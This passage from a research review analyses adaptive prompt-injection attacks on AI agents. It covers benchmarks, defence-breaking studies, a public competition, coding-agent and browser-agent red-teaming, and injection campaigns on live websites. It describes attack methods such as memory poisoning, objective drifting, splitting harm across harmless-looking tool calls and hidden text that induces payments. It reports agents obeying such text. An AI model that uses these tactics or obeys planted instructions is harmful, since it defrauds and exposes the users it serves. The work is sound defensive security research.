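- Objective drifting gradually changes what the agent is trying to achieve. For example, product descriptions might lead a shopping agent to care about brands when the user asked for low prices.
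- Memory poisoning plants false preferences or precedents, which the agent later uses to justify something it would normally refuse.

The table compares these with a fixed one-message attack from AgentDojo, which Jiang and colleagues used as a baseline for task injection.

| Agent's model | One fixed message | Task injection | Objective drifting | Memory poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% | 92.2% | 48.0% |
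| Llama-3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% | 67.4% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 79.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% | 73.7% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 15.8% | 67.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% | 38.8% |

GPT-5.1 would look almost immune if researchers tested it only with the fixed message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted task injection completely but failed in more than a third of the memory cases. One of the user attacks, which divides a harmful job into tool calls that each look harmless, succeeded in 73.3% of cases against Claude and in at least 90% against every other model.

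Unlike the fixed message, the long task injection takes several turns and adapts to the agent's responses, so Jiang and colleagues varied these two factors separately on GPT-4o and Qwen-3. Adding turns helped the attack more than adding rounds of text revision. Against GPT-4o, the success rate of task injection rose to about 80% as the turn limit increased to five.

They also tested simple defences, and the results were more mixed than their conclusion that methods designed for single messages do not work well against long attacks. A classifier that looks for instructions in tool results cut the success rate of task injection from 79.9% to 12.7% on GPT-4o and from 43.1% to 13.8% on Gemini 3 Flash. It did much less against memory poisoning, where the success rate on Gemini fell only from 67.3% to 55.1%.

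*AgentDoG2* presents a newer test, ManipulationArena, in which the attacker revises its plan while the agent is still working. Runs average 23 tool calls. Across seven types of attack, the average attack success rate was nearly twice that of matching attacks in AgentLAB and another benchmark. But the matching attacks ran on different tasks. ManipulationArena's 888 cases also come from only 30 tasks, and all use plans that had already worked once. The higher success rate could reflect this selection of plans as well as the attacker's ability to adapt during a run.

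OpenART, DREAM and AgentLAB all find that attackers do better when they can spread an attack over many steps. In all three, attacks on Claude models had the lowest overall success rates. None of the papers separates the length of the agent's task from the number of chances the attacker gets. Each extra turn in AgentLAB gives the attacker another opportunity to influence the agent, and each extra step in DREAM is another attack. OpenART varies the task, but its longer scenarios also give the attacker more to change.

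Long interactions do not always produce high failure rates. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in conversations that averaged 14.7 turns, with an attacker that adapted its requests. GPT-5.6 Sol did something unsafe in 2% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 4%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 41% and Mistral Large 3 reached 58%. Many of these attacks come from the user, and each scenario has explicit policies on what the agent may do. GPT-5.5, the version before GPT-5.6, leaked private data in 88.5% of OpenART's cases. Such a large difference between consecutive versions is probably due more to what each test lets the attacker do than to any improvement in the model.

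## How much do adaptive attacks find that fixed tests miss?

The simplest way to find out what a fixed test misses is to run a static attack and an adaptive attack against the same agent. IterInject did this for agents with no defence. The result matters more for defended agents, because operators choose defences based on test results.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates (ASRs) near zero. They drew on four families of attack:

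- Gradient methods use a model's internals to choose tokens. The researchers used one against a single jailbreak defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on the scores that its attempts earn.
- Search has a language model rewrite promising candidates, while a second model scores the results from 1 to 10.
- Human attackers, more than 500 of them, competed for $20,000 in prizes.

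For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they expected to work best. They got past all twelve defences, most of them with an attack success rate above 90%. Eight of the defences protect agents, and the researchers tested those in AgentDojo. The other four protect models against jailbreaks or against injections in tasks without tools.

Two of the eight defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks off outside text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. AgentDojo's fixed attack had an attack success rate (ASR) as low as 1% against these defences, and the search raised it above 95% for both. Against MetaSecAlign, a Llama model trained to resist injections, the ASR rose from a reported 2% to 96%.

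The full results vary more than these figures do. The table covers two of the four models on 80 AgentDojo cases, and the search could use up to 800 queries per case.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
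| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (compares two runs of the agent) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack already showed that Spotlighting did almost nothing. The 1% figure comes from running Spotlighting on top of MetaSecAlign, which was itself trained against injections. The fixed test was most misleading on GPT-5 Mini, where it scored 0% with every defence and with none, so it could not show whether any of the defences worked.

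Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness. This fits the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the search's attack success rate from 75% to 47%, or about 22 fewer broken cases out of 80. The size of this effect is uncertain because the researchers ran one search per case and report that results vary a lot between runs. They expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

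The experiment with MELON helps separate the two meanings of "adaptive". On a Llama model, the search had an ASR of 76% with no information about the defence. When the researchers gave the attacking model full knowledge of how MELON works, the ASR rose by 19 points to 95%. Blind revision had therefore already found most of the weakness.

### How far the result reaches

The study shows only that the twelve defences it tested failed. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make the agent plan its actions before it reads any outside content. In most of their scenarios, an injection could not change such a plan, so the attack could not succeed. They point out that these defences suit only some tasks and reduce utility.

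They also tested the defences mostly one at a time, except in the runs that added a second defence to MetaSecAlign. Attacks still had a 64% success rate against the strongest of these pairs, MetaSecAlign with PIGuard. The paper states that the attacks also got past several filters at once, but its AgentDojo results include no figures for two filters together.

After each attempt against a filter, the attacker got feedback on whether the filter had flagged the text and with what confidence. An outsider would not normally get this help.

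The attacks and benchmarks differed between defences, so the twelve results cannot be used to rank the defences, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge. A defence with an ASR of 96% on one benchmark may be no worse than one with 80% on another.

### People against automated search

In the human part of the study, participants wrote injections for AgentDojo scenarios and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence, so they could adapt only by revising their injections based on what they observed.

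Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search broke 69% within 800 queries. People collectively broke all 29: for each scenario, at least one person succeeded.

This comparison favours the humans, because the search had one run per scenario, while many people tried each scenario independently and only one of them had to succeed. The gap is smaller when the search is compared with individuals. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search did. Nasr and colleagues expect that the search would do considerably better with several independent runs.

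The search also depended on Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its injections. Hofer and colleagues found with GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini that a more capable attacking model can find many more working injections. The 69% figure therefore applies to automated attackers of 2025, and newer models may well have narrowed the gap.

The competition also shows that raw success rates can be misleading when people choose what to try. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% succeeded with it. With PromptGuard, the rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. These defences probably did not make the agent that much easier to attack. Participants may have reused text that had worked on the undefended version, or the people who attempted the two versions may have differed in skill.

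### Tailoring an attack to a defence

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of designing an attack around a particular defence. It tests eight defences, including detectors, prompt changes and retraining, on 100 cases from InjecAgent with two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. Every adaptive attack had a success rate above 50%.

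These were white-box attacks. The attacker had the weights of the agent's model and of the defence, and used gradients to find a string of tokens to add to a plain instruction. The results show that the defences can fail, but not that an attacker without the weights could find the same strings.

Part of the increase also comes from optimisation in general, rather than from adapting to the defences. On Llama3-8B, the plain instruction had an ASR of only 9% with no defence, so any good optimisation would have raised it. For two defences, Zhan, Fang and colleagues also tested strings optimised against the undefended agent, which can be compared with attacks built for the defence.

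| Defence | Model | String optimised with no defence | String optimised for this defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for unnatural text | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Filter for unnatural text | Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing outside text | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing outside text | Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% |

A developer who tested paraphrasing on Llama3-8B with a strong but generic attack would have measured an 8% attack success rate and might have thought the defence worked. Testing with an optimised attack is therefore not enough unless the attack is optimised against the defence. The difference between generic and adaptive attacks may be smaller for injections in ordinary language, since both of these defences target the odd token strings that gradient methods produce.

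The attacks succeeded less often when the agent had to act twice. Averaged over the defences, the attack success rate on Llama3-8B was 87% for a single harmful action but 57% for collecting private data and then sending it out. The attack strings targeted only the agent's first action. The study did not measure how the defences affected ordinary tasks.

### A cheap attacker that sees only successes

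The attacker in AutoDojo, the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, receives much less information, only a count of its successes. The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro takes a ranked list of earlier attempts, proposes reasons why they worked or failed, and writes one new injection. After six rounds, the search returns the best injection.

Ma and colleagues ran this search against ten defences and five models, on 389 cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel settings. The table gives the ASR of AgentDojo's fixed attack, then AutoDojo's. DRIFT and CaMeL restrict what the agent may do, while PIGuard and DataFilter remove suspect text.

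| Defence | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% → 52.4% | 6.9% → 8.7% | 50.4% → 34.7% | 22.6% → 16.5% | 0.3% → 1.8% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% → 46.8% | 3.1% → 5.4% | 54.5% → 36.2% | 13.9% → 13.4% | 0.0% → 1.8% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% → 28.0% | 0.0% → 5.1% | 0.0% → 4.6% | 0.0% → 10.5% | 0.0% → 0.8% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% → 33.4% | 0.8% → 4.6% | 14.4% → 26.5% | 2.3% → 14.7% | 0.0% → 1.5% |
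| DRIFT | 2.6% → 6.4% | 0.3% → 1.0% | 3.9% → 9.0% | 1.3% → 2.8% | 0.3% → 1.5% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% → 0.0% | 1.8% → 1.8% | 0.3% → 0.3% | 0.8% → 0.5% | 0.3% → 0.5% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on all five models, but more than a quarter of the adaptive attacks succeeded on GPT-4o-mini. AutoDojo's ASR against PIGuard on that model was highest, at 54.2%, where the user had left the choice of action to outside content, though this group has only 24 cases. It was 17.3% where the user had specified everything. CaMeL held up about equally well under fixed and adaptive attacks, so a low ASR on a fixed test is sometimes accurate.

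In several cells, the adaptive attack does worse than the fixed one. Ma and colleagues explain that they required AutoDojo to return a newly written injection, even when one of the existing attacks it started from worked better, so that they could measure what the new text added. A real attacker could use whichever text worked best on each target, so the larger of the two numbers in each cell is a lower bound on what that attacker could achieve.

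The increases are far smaller than those Nasr and colleagues found. Against PIGuard, their search had an ASR of 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while AutoDojo reached 4.6% on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. The studies differ in almost every way that could matter, including budget, feedback, tasks and model. Nasr and colleagues also wrote a separate injection for each case, while AutoDojo needs a single injection that works for many users.

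Ma and colleagues varied some of these factors on GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard. Doubling the budget to twelve rounds raised the ASR only from 28.0% to 30.8%. Showing the attacker a separate result for each user request raised the ASR on travel tasks from 8.6% to 15.7%. Giving it the filter's scores and the reason for each failure lowered the overall ASR to 23.4%. The attacking model used this information to get more text past the filter, but that text was less effective at steering the agent. More feedback therefore does not always help, and the filter scores alone probably do not explain the high rates in the earlier study. Ma and colleagues ran each condition once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

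AutoDojo's results are closer to what the invoice thief could achieve, but its attacker still gets more than six practice runs. Each of the six rounds tests the new injection on several user requests, so a full search can involve dozens of runs.

### A large public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition with a $40,000 prize pool. Over three weeks, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The scenarios involved tool use, coding and operating a computer. In most of them, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer.

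The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues calculated these rates by dividing successes by all attempts, including early drafts and beginners' attempts. Automated searches report higher rates, but those usually measure the share of cases the search eventually breaks. When Dziemian and colleagues counted scenarios instead, participants had broken 13 of 37 (35%) at least once on Claude Opus 4.5, and all 37 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

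The rule about hiding the action lowers the rates further. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the conditions on its final answer. Participants could try an injection many times before submitting it for judging. The overall success rate is 3.2% across all attempts, but 12.8% across the 67,634 submissions.

For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Participants did not run out of working attacks, even on the most resistant models. They may not have kept finding new weaknesses, though, because they could reword an injection that had already worked and count it again. One participant submitted 63 near-identical injections that worked across 21 scenarios and nine models.

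The attackers had some advantages. They could see the whole conversation up to the injection and knew which action to aim for. The organisers had asked vendors to turn off their filters, and most models ran without extended reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That is reasonable as far as access goes, but a more skilled group or a longer competition could have broken more scenarios.

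### Why a success rate needs a budget

The competition's two figures for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% of attempts and 35% of scenarios, describe the same events. A low rate can still mean a high risk. If independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5%, this gives

- 1 attempt: 5%
- 20 attempts: 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%
- 100 attempts: 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

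If the bookkeeper's assistant pays invoices once a week, the thief makes 20 attempts in under five months and 100 in a little under two years. An attacker can make attempts much faster by placing the same text where many agents will read it.

But real attempts are not independent, so the formula overstates the chance that repeated attempts succeed, sometimes badly. Some targets are much easier than others. If 5% of agents always fall for an attack and the rest never do, the average ASR is 5%, but a hundred attempts on one randomly chosen agent still have only a 5% chance of at least one success. Attempts also resemble one another, so if one wording fails because the agent distrusts its central claim, a light rewrite will probably fail too.

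An adaptive attacker's chance of success can rise during the search as it learns from earlier attempts. In real use, the defender can also learn, for instance by blocking a sender after the first suspicious invoice.

The competition gives a rough idea of how much these effects matter. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or about 324 per scenario if they had spread them evenly. With independent attempts and the same 0.5% chance everywhere, they should have broken about

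1 − 0.995³²⁴ ≈ 80%

of the scenarios. They broke 35%. Uneven effort accounts for some of the difference, but the successes were probably also concentrated in the easier scenarios.

Hofer and colleagues' results on GPT-5 show a similar pattern. Single-task and universal TAP had almost the same ASR, 4.5% and 4.7%, but single-task TAP succeeded at least once on about 14% of the task pairs, compared with 30% for universal TAP. The universal attacks worked on more pairs but less reliably on each, though an operator who saw only the ASR would think the two equally dangerous.

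Hofer and colleagues describe four attempts per pair, but four attempts with an average success rate of 4.7% could break at most about 19% of the pairs. The 30% apparently counts 24 runs per pair, because they tested each finished injection six times. If those runs had been independent, with the same 4.7% success rate on every pair, they would have broken about 68% of the pairs.

An attack success rate (ASR) is informative only alongside the number of attempts, what counted as an attempt, and what the attacker learned from each one. A curve showing the share of cases broken after 1, 10, 100 and more attempts is better than any single number. Averages of the effort required can mislead. Nasr and colleagues report that their search needed a median of 58 queries to break undefended GPT-5 Mini, but this excludes the quarter of cases it never broke.

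### What fixed tests are still good for

A fixed test needs far fewer runs of the agent than an adaptive one. Running AgentDojo's stock attack once on each of Nasr and colleagues' 80 cases takes 80 runs. Their adaptive search can take up to 64,000 runs on the same cases, and it must be repeated for each new combination of model and defence. Most searches stop well before the limit, but few developers would have the resources to repeat the adaptive test after each small change to a product.

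Fixed tests are useful for rejecting bad defences. If a stock attack often succeeds, as it did against Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a developer can tell that the defence is weak without running an adaptive search. But PIGuard's results show that a defence can be weak even when stock attacks rarely succeed against it.

Fixed tests also suit regression checks, which look for old problems that have come back. A developer can keep every injection that has worked and run them all after each update to the model, the prompt or the tools. Each injection needs several runs, because an attack that worked once may fail the next time by chance. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed.

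Testing every agent with the same attacks can also make comparisons fairer, because an adaptive search writes different text for each agent and one may score better because its search was unlucky. Dziemian and colleagues ran the same 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on 15 models, except that they left out the computer-use attacks for models that cannot process images. The models ranked in broadly the same order as in the competition. The ASR was 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which is good evidence that the newer model resists those particular attacks better.

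The choice of attacks limits such comparisons. Claude Opus 4.5 had an ASR of only 2.5% on this set, but most of the attacks came from less resistant models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. A small set of attacks collected from the most resistant models would therefore be a harder test than a large set collected from weak ones.

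Any fixed set of attacks also becomes less useful over time, because developers can train on attacks they have seen. Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 of the successful attacks, all of which worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. They share the full data with two government institutes and plan to run quarterly competitions with new scenarios and current models.

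## How exposed are agents in real use?

Most of the attackers in these experiments could see the agent's replies or tool calls, or at least learned which attempts had worked. Someone attacking a product that other people use has to find a source of feedback first.

### What an outsider can learn

The simplest way to study an agent's behaviour is to use the product. Anyone can open an account with a consumer browser agent or coding agent, give it a task and watch what it does. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers by hand in this way, using the versions available to ordinary customers. But such an account lacks the victim's stored memory, settings and connected services. It is also little help in attacking an assistant that a firm has built for itself, such as one that pays invoices from a private folder.

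An attacker might instead practise on a private copy of the agent, made by running its software with the same model or a similar one. A copy allows far more practice than a live product, but it may differ from the real target in ways the attacker cannot see.

The attacker's remaining source of feedback is a visible effect, such as a payment, a changed web page or a new comment on a public project. An invoice thief who receives no money can't tell whether the assistant refused, missed the document or didn't run that week.

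Feedback from a live product is less useful to an attacker than feedback in a laboratory. The attacker usually does not know what the user will ask, so a failure may mean only that the planted text had nothing to do with the task. Pages also change between attempts, which makes results hard to compare. Repeated probing may alert the provider, which can limit or close the attacker's account.

Products also change while an attacker is studying them. During Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests in early 2026, an update let Chrome's agent type into web pages. In their early trials, ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, sometimes included content from embedded pages. In later trials, it consistently left that content out when its more autonomous Agent Mode was off. If an attack stops working after such a change, the attacker cannot easily tell whether the weakness is gone or the attack's wording no longer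 works.

### Laboratory tests of coding agents

Safety teams face the same uncertainty when they retest an agent after an update. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) try to reduce it by recording both each attack and why it worked. Their system, AHA, stores "vulnerability concepts", each of which describes a weakness, the condition that makes it possible, and an observation that would prove the explanation wrong.

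AHA is itself a group of AI agents. One of them commits to an explanation before another writes the attack, so that AHA cannot invent the explanation to fit the result. AHA then runs the attack in a fresh sandbox, and a further agent compares the trajectory with the explanation and labels it confirmed, falsified or inconclusive. AHA keeps a concept only if it has at least three confirmations, including one from a successful attack, and

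(confirmations + 1) / (conclusive tests + 2) ≥ 0.6

A concept with three confirmations in four conclusive tests scores (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 0.67, and passes. With three in five, it scores (3 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 0.57, and fails. Adding 1 to the confirmations and 2 to the tests keeps a short run of lucky results from looking like certainty.

The targets were Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Mao and colleagues ran both with MiniMax-M2.7, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which are models from other companies. The results therefore concern the two products' software, not the Claude and GPT models that customers normally use with it. The same limit applies to *IterInject*'s test of Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were used only on the attacking side.

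After the search, AHA had one attempt at each new case, with no feedback. This resembles an attacker practising on a copy and then planting a single injection, except that AHA had access to the task's context. The table shows success rates averaged over the three models. "Best rival" is the most successful of five other search methods, and "published attacks" are those that came with each benchmark, replayed unchanged.

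| Benchmark and type of attack | Agent | AHA | Best rival | Published attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard: the user is the attacker | Claude Code | 77.4% | 58.5% | 65.2% |
| AgentHazard: the user is the attacker | Codex | 74.8% | 64.5% | 54.8% |
| AgentDyn: indirect injection | Claude Code | 25.0% | 11.3% | 10.7% |
| AgentDyn: indirect injection | Codex | 20.2% | 6.6% | 5.4% |
| DTap: both types | Claude Code | 47.6% | 41.5% | 48.6% |
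| DTap: both types | Codex | 36.7% | 34.7% | 37.1% |

The paper's main result is an average success rate of 47.0% for AHA, compared with 32.8% for the strongest rival search. Much of AHA's average comes from attacks by malicious users, who are all of the attackers in AgentHazard and some of those in DTap. For outsiders who plant text, the relevant results are from AgentDyn, where success depended heavily on the model. AHA succeeded in 38% to 41% of cases with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and in 9% to 20% with the other two models. Each of these rates is based on only 56 cases.

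The comparison with rival searches also leaves out the published attacks, which were the strongest alternative. Averaged over the six rows, they succeeded in 37.0% of cases, more than any rival search, and they slightly beat AHA on DTap. AHA also used stronger attacking models than its rivals. When it used the same model as they did against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code, it tied with the best of the four rivals in that comparison on AgentHazard and led by about a point on DTap. It kept a clear lead only on AgentDyn, with 33.9% against 23.2%.

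The recorded explanations may be more useful than the success rates. Mao and colleagues sort 117 concepts into eight families. The largest covers agents that accept a claim of authority without checking it, and it appeared in 15 of the 18 combinations of benchmark, model and agent. In one concept from this family, an agent accepted a claim of ownership in place of valid credentials. This was possible because a privileged action needed no independent authorisation. Eight tests confirmed this explanation and none refuted it. The next largest family covers harm split across steps, in which a series of routine-looking edits together removes a safeguard.

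Across all the concepts, AHA recorded 574 confirmations and 85 refutations. These are weaker evidence than independent replications, because the agents that proposed and judged each explanation used the same underlying model. A repair experiment gives better support for the explanations. Mao and colleagues blocked the enabling condition for each family that occurred on AgentHazard and replayed the old attacks, whose success rate fell by 36 percentage points on average. The attacks did not adapt to the repairs, so the drop is better evidence that the explanations were right than that the repairs would last.

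AHA's concepts also transferred fairly well. On AgentHazard, concepts found on one model were on average 88% as successful as those found on the target itself. Moving concepts between Claude Code and Codex lowered success by 6 to 9 points. Explanations in ordinary language thus seem to transfer between models better than the odd token strings that Hofer and colleagues tested, although most of this evidence comes from attacks by the user. Transfer was worse when the kind of work changed, with concepts from DTap succeeding in only 7.7% of cases on AgentDyn. For an attacker who practises on a copy of the agent, matching the target's kind of work may therefore matter more than matching its model.

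Other laboratory studies have attacked coding products with a wider range of models. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (2025) got all six products it tested, including Cursor, Copilot and Claude Code, to run code of the attacker's choosing. That result required only one success per product, so it shows that none of the six was immune in 2025 but not how often an attack would work. OpenART also attacked agent programs in everyday use, but gave its attacker far more access than a stranger would have.

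### Agents built into browsers

A browser's same-origin policy normally prevents a malicious page from reading or changing a bank's page that is open at the same time. The policy also applies when one page displays another site in a frame, as many pages do to show advertisements. A browser agent can weaken this protection because it may read both sites and carry information from one to the other.

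In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested what seven browser agents could do. To steal data across sites, an attacker needs an agent that can read another site's content, can act on a page, and follows injected instructions.

| Browser agent | Reads frames from other sites | Types text when the user asks | Obeyed a page in a simple test |
|---|---|---|---|
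| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | With permission | With permission |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

Four of the seven browsers could therefore expose one site's data to another if an injection succeeded. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated this theft only on Atlas in Agent Mode, where a page could get data from a frame embedded in it and a frame could get data from the page around it. Theft by a frame is probably more dangerous, since many pages display third-party advertisements, while sites with private data often refuse to appear inside other pages.

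A "no" in the last column of the table shows that one naive attempt failed. Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not try to find better wording because they were studying the browsers' design, so an adaptive search might get a different result. The simple test was easier for an attacker than most situations, since the user told the agent to do what the page said. The difference in design between the browsers is better established. Firefox's agent received only the text of the outer page, so no wording in that text could make it read a frame it had never received.

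Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read passwords that appeared on screen only as dots. Claude for Chrome could also run its own code inside any page, including a frame from another site, though the researchers demonstrated this by asking for it as the user. Three of the products combined information from different sites in their chat history, so a false statement on one site could later appear in an answer about another without any injected command.

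The vendors disagreed about how serious the findings were. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete injection attack. Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged it, and Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied when the paper came out. Google has described a design for Chrome that limits the agent to sites related to the user's task, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how Chrome decides which sites are related, or whether a malicious page could influence that decision. They advise people to avoid agentic browsers for now.

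The security company Trail of Bits has demonstrated similar problems. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes working attacks that steal data and confuse one login session with another. Such attacks were possible in January 2026. The vendors declined to coordinate on disclosure, so the article does not name the products, and readers cannot tell whether later updates stopped the attacks.

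### Injected text on live websites

Criminals have already put text on public websites to manipulate agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes two campaigns. In one, the attacker published fake documentation for a programming tool and manipulated search results so that agents would find it. Text hidden from human visitors presented a small payment as a routine step in getting the tool to work. In the other, the attacker imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to convince AI systems that the copy was the official site.

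To test the pages, Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox with 26 models. Four of the models made the payment (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two Llama models). In a separate test of the DeBank copy, GPT-5.4 judged the site genuine when it saw the page alongside other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when it saw the page alone. No model judged the copy genuine when it also had the real site for comparison.

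Zscaler measured these results on an agent of its own design, though it calls them "measurable real-world impact". It reports no case in which a customer's agent paid. The cryptocurrency wallet in the first campaign had received money, but the sums were larger than the amount requested on the page and may have come from earlier frauds. Human visitors to the page saw the same payment request, so even if a payment matched the requested amount, the attacker could not tell from it whether an agent had obeyed the hidden text.

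Other security companies have found similar pages. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents* in March 2026. According to VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, the group documented 22 techniques and saw active abuse in its monitoring data. OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* summarises ten injections that researchers at Forcepoint found on live sites, with aims that included fraud, deleting data and stealing access keys. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, point out that site owners and contributors, as well as outside criminals, can embed instructions for AI systems in pages, so a count of injections doesn't measure the number of attacks or victims.

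None of these campaigns is known to have been adaptive. Zscaler doesn't report that any attacker watched how agents responded and revised the text. In the first campaign, the attacker ran ten software repositories that linked to similar sites, each with a different cover story. This could be a crude test of which story works, but Zscaler's account doesn't show that the attacker compared the results. The injections Forcepoint found used the same templates across several domains, which looks more like copying than revision.

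This is weak evidence that criminals do not adapt their attacks. An attacker who practises on a private copy leaves no trace of the failed versions, and the finished injection looks the same as one written in a single attempt. A researcher who visits a live page only once also cannot tell whether the attacker has been revising it. Criminals may also have little reason to adapt yet if fixed text already works on some of the agents that visit.

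### What developers publish

Developers attack their own models before release and publish some of the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. One of Anthropic's system cards reports adaptive tests separately for coding, computer use and browser use, along with a live bug bounty that pays outsiders for successful attacks.

The table gives success rates for attacks on Anthropic's models in 2026. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat's account of the February system card. The later coding figures come from Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that reviewed the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Decoder reported the results of a general injection test by the security firm Gray Swan.

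| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
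| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

The results for Opus 4.6 show how misleading a single figure for a model can be. The same model resisted every coding attack and, given enough attempts, failed most of the computer-use tests. Safeguards reduced the failures at 200 attempts by about a quarter but still left more than half. If every attempt at computer use had had an independent 17.8% chance, the attacker would have reached

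1 − 0.822¹⁰ ≈ 86%

after only ten attempts, more than the attacker achieved in 200. As in the public competition, some scenarios were evidently much harder than others.

Figures from different cards are hard to compare, even for the same kind of task and the same number of attempts. Opus 4.6 had an attack success rate of 0% on coding in February, while the June card reported 2.09% for the newer Opus 4.8. The newer model may have been more vulnerable, or Anthropic may have used a stronger attacker or harder scenarios. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is more reliable because both figures appear in the same card.

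It also matters what a percentage counts. If Fable 5's 0.41% is the share of scenarios that the attacker eventually broke, an attacker with 200 attempts would nearly always fail. If it is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 would be

1 − 0.9959²⁰⁰ ≈ 56%

Gray Swan's results suggest a real improvement from Opus 4.8 to the newer models. The order among the newer models is less certain. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, yet their scores differ by 0.2 points, and Opus 5 leads Mythos 5 by only 0.6 points.

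The most striking result is for browser use. Anthropic's July system card for Opus 5 lists injection resistance as one of the areas of greatest improvement, and The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. Zero failures in 129 cases does not mean zero risk. If the scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, a true failure rate p could be as high as about 2.3% and still have a 5% chance of producing this result, since

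(1 − 0.023)¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05

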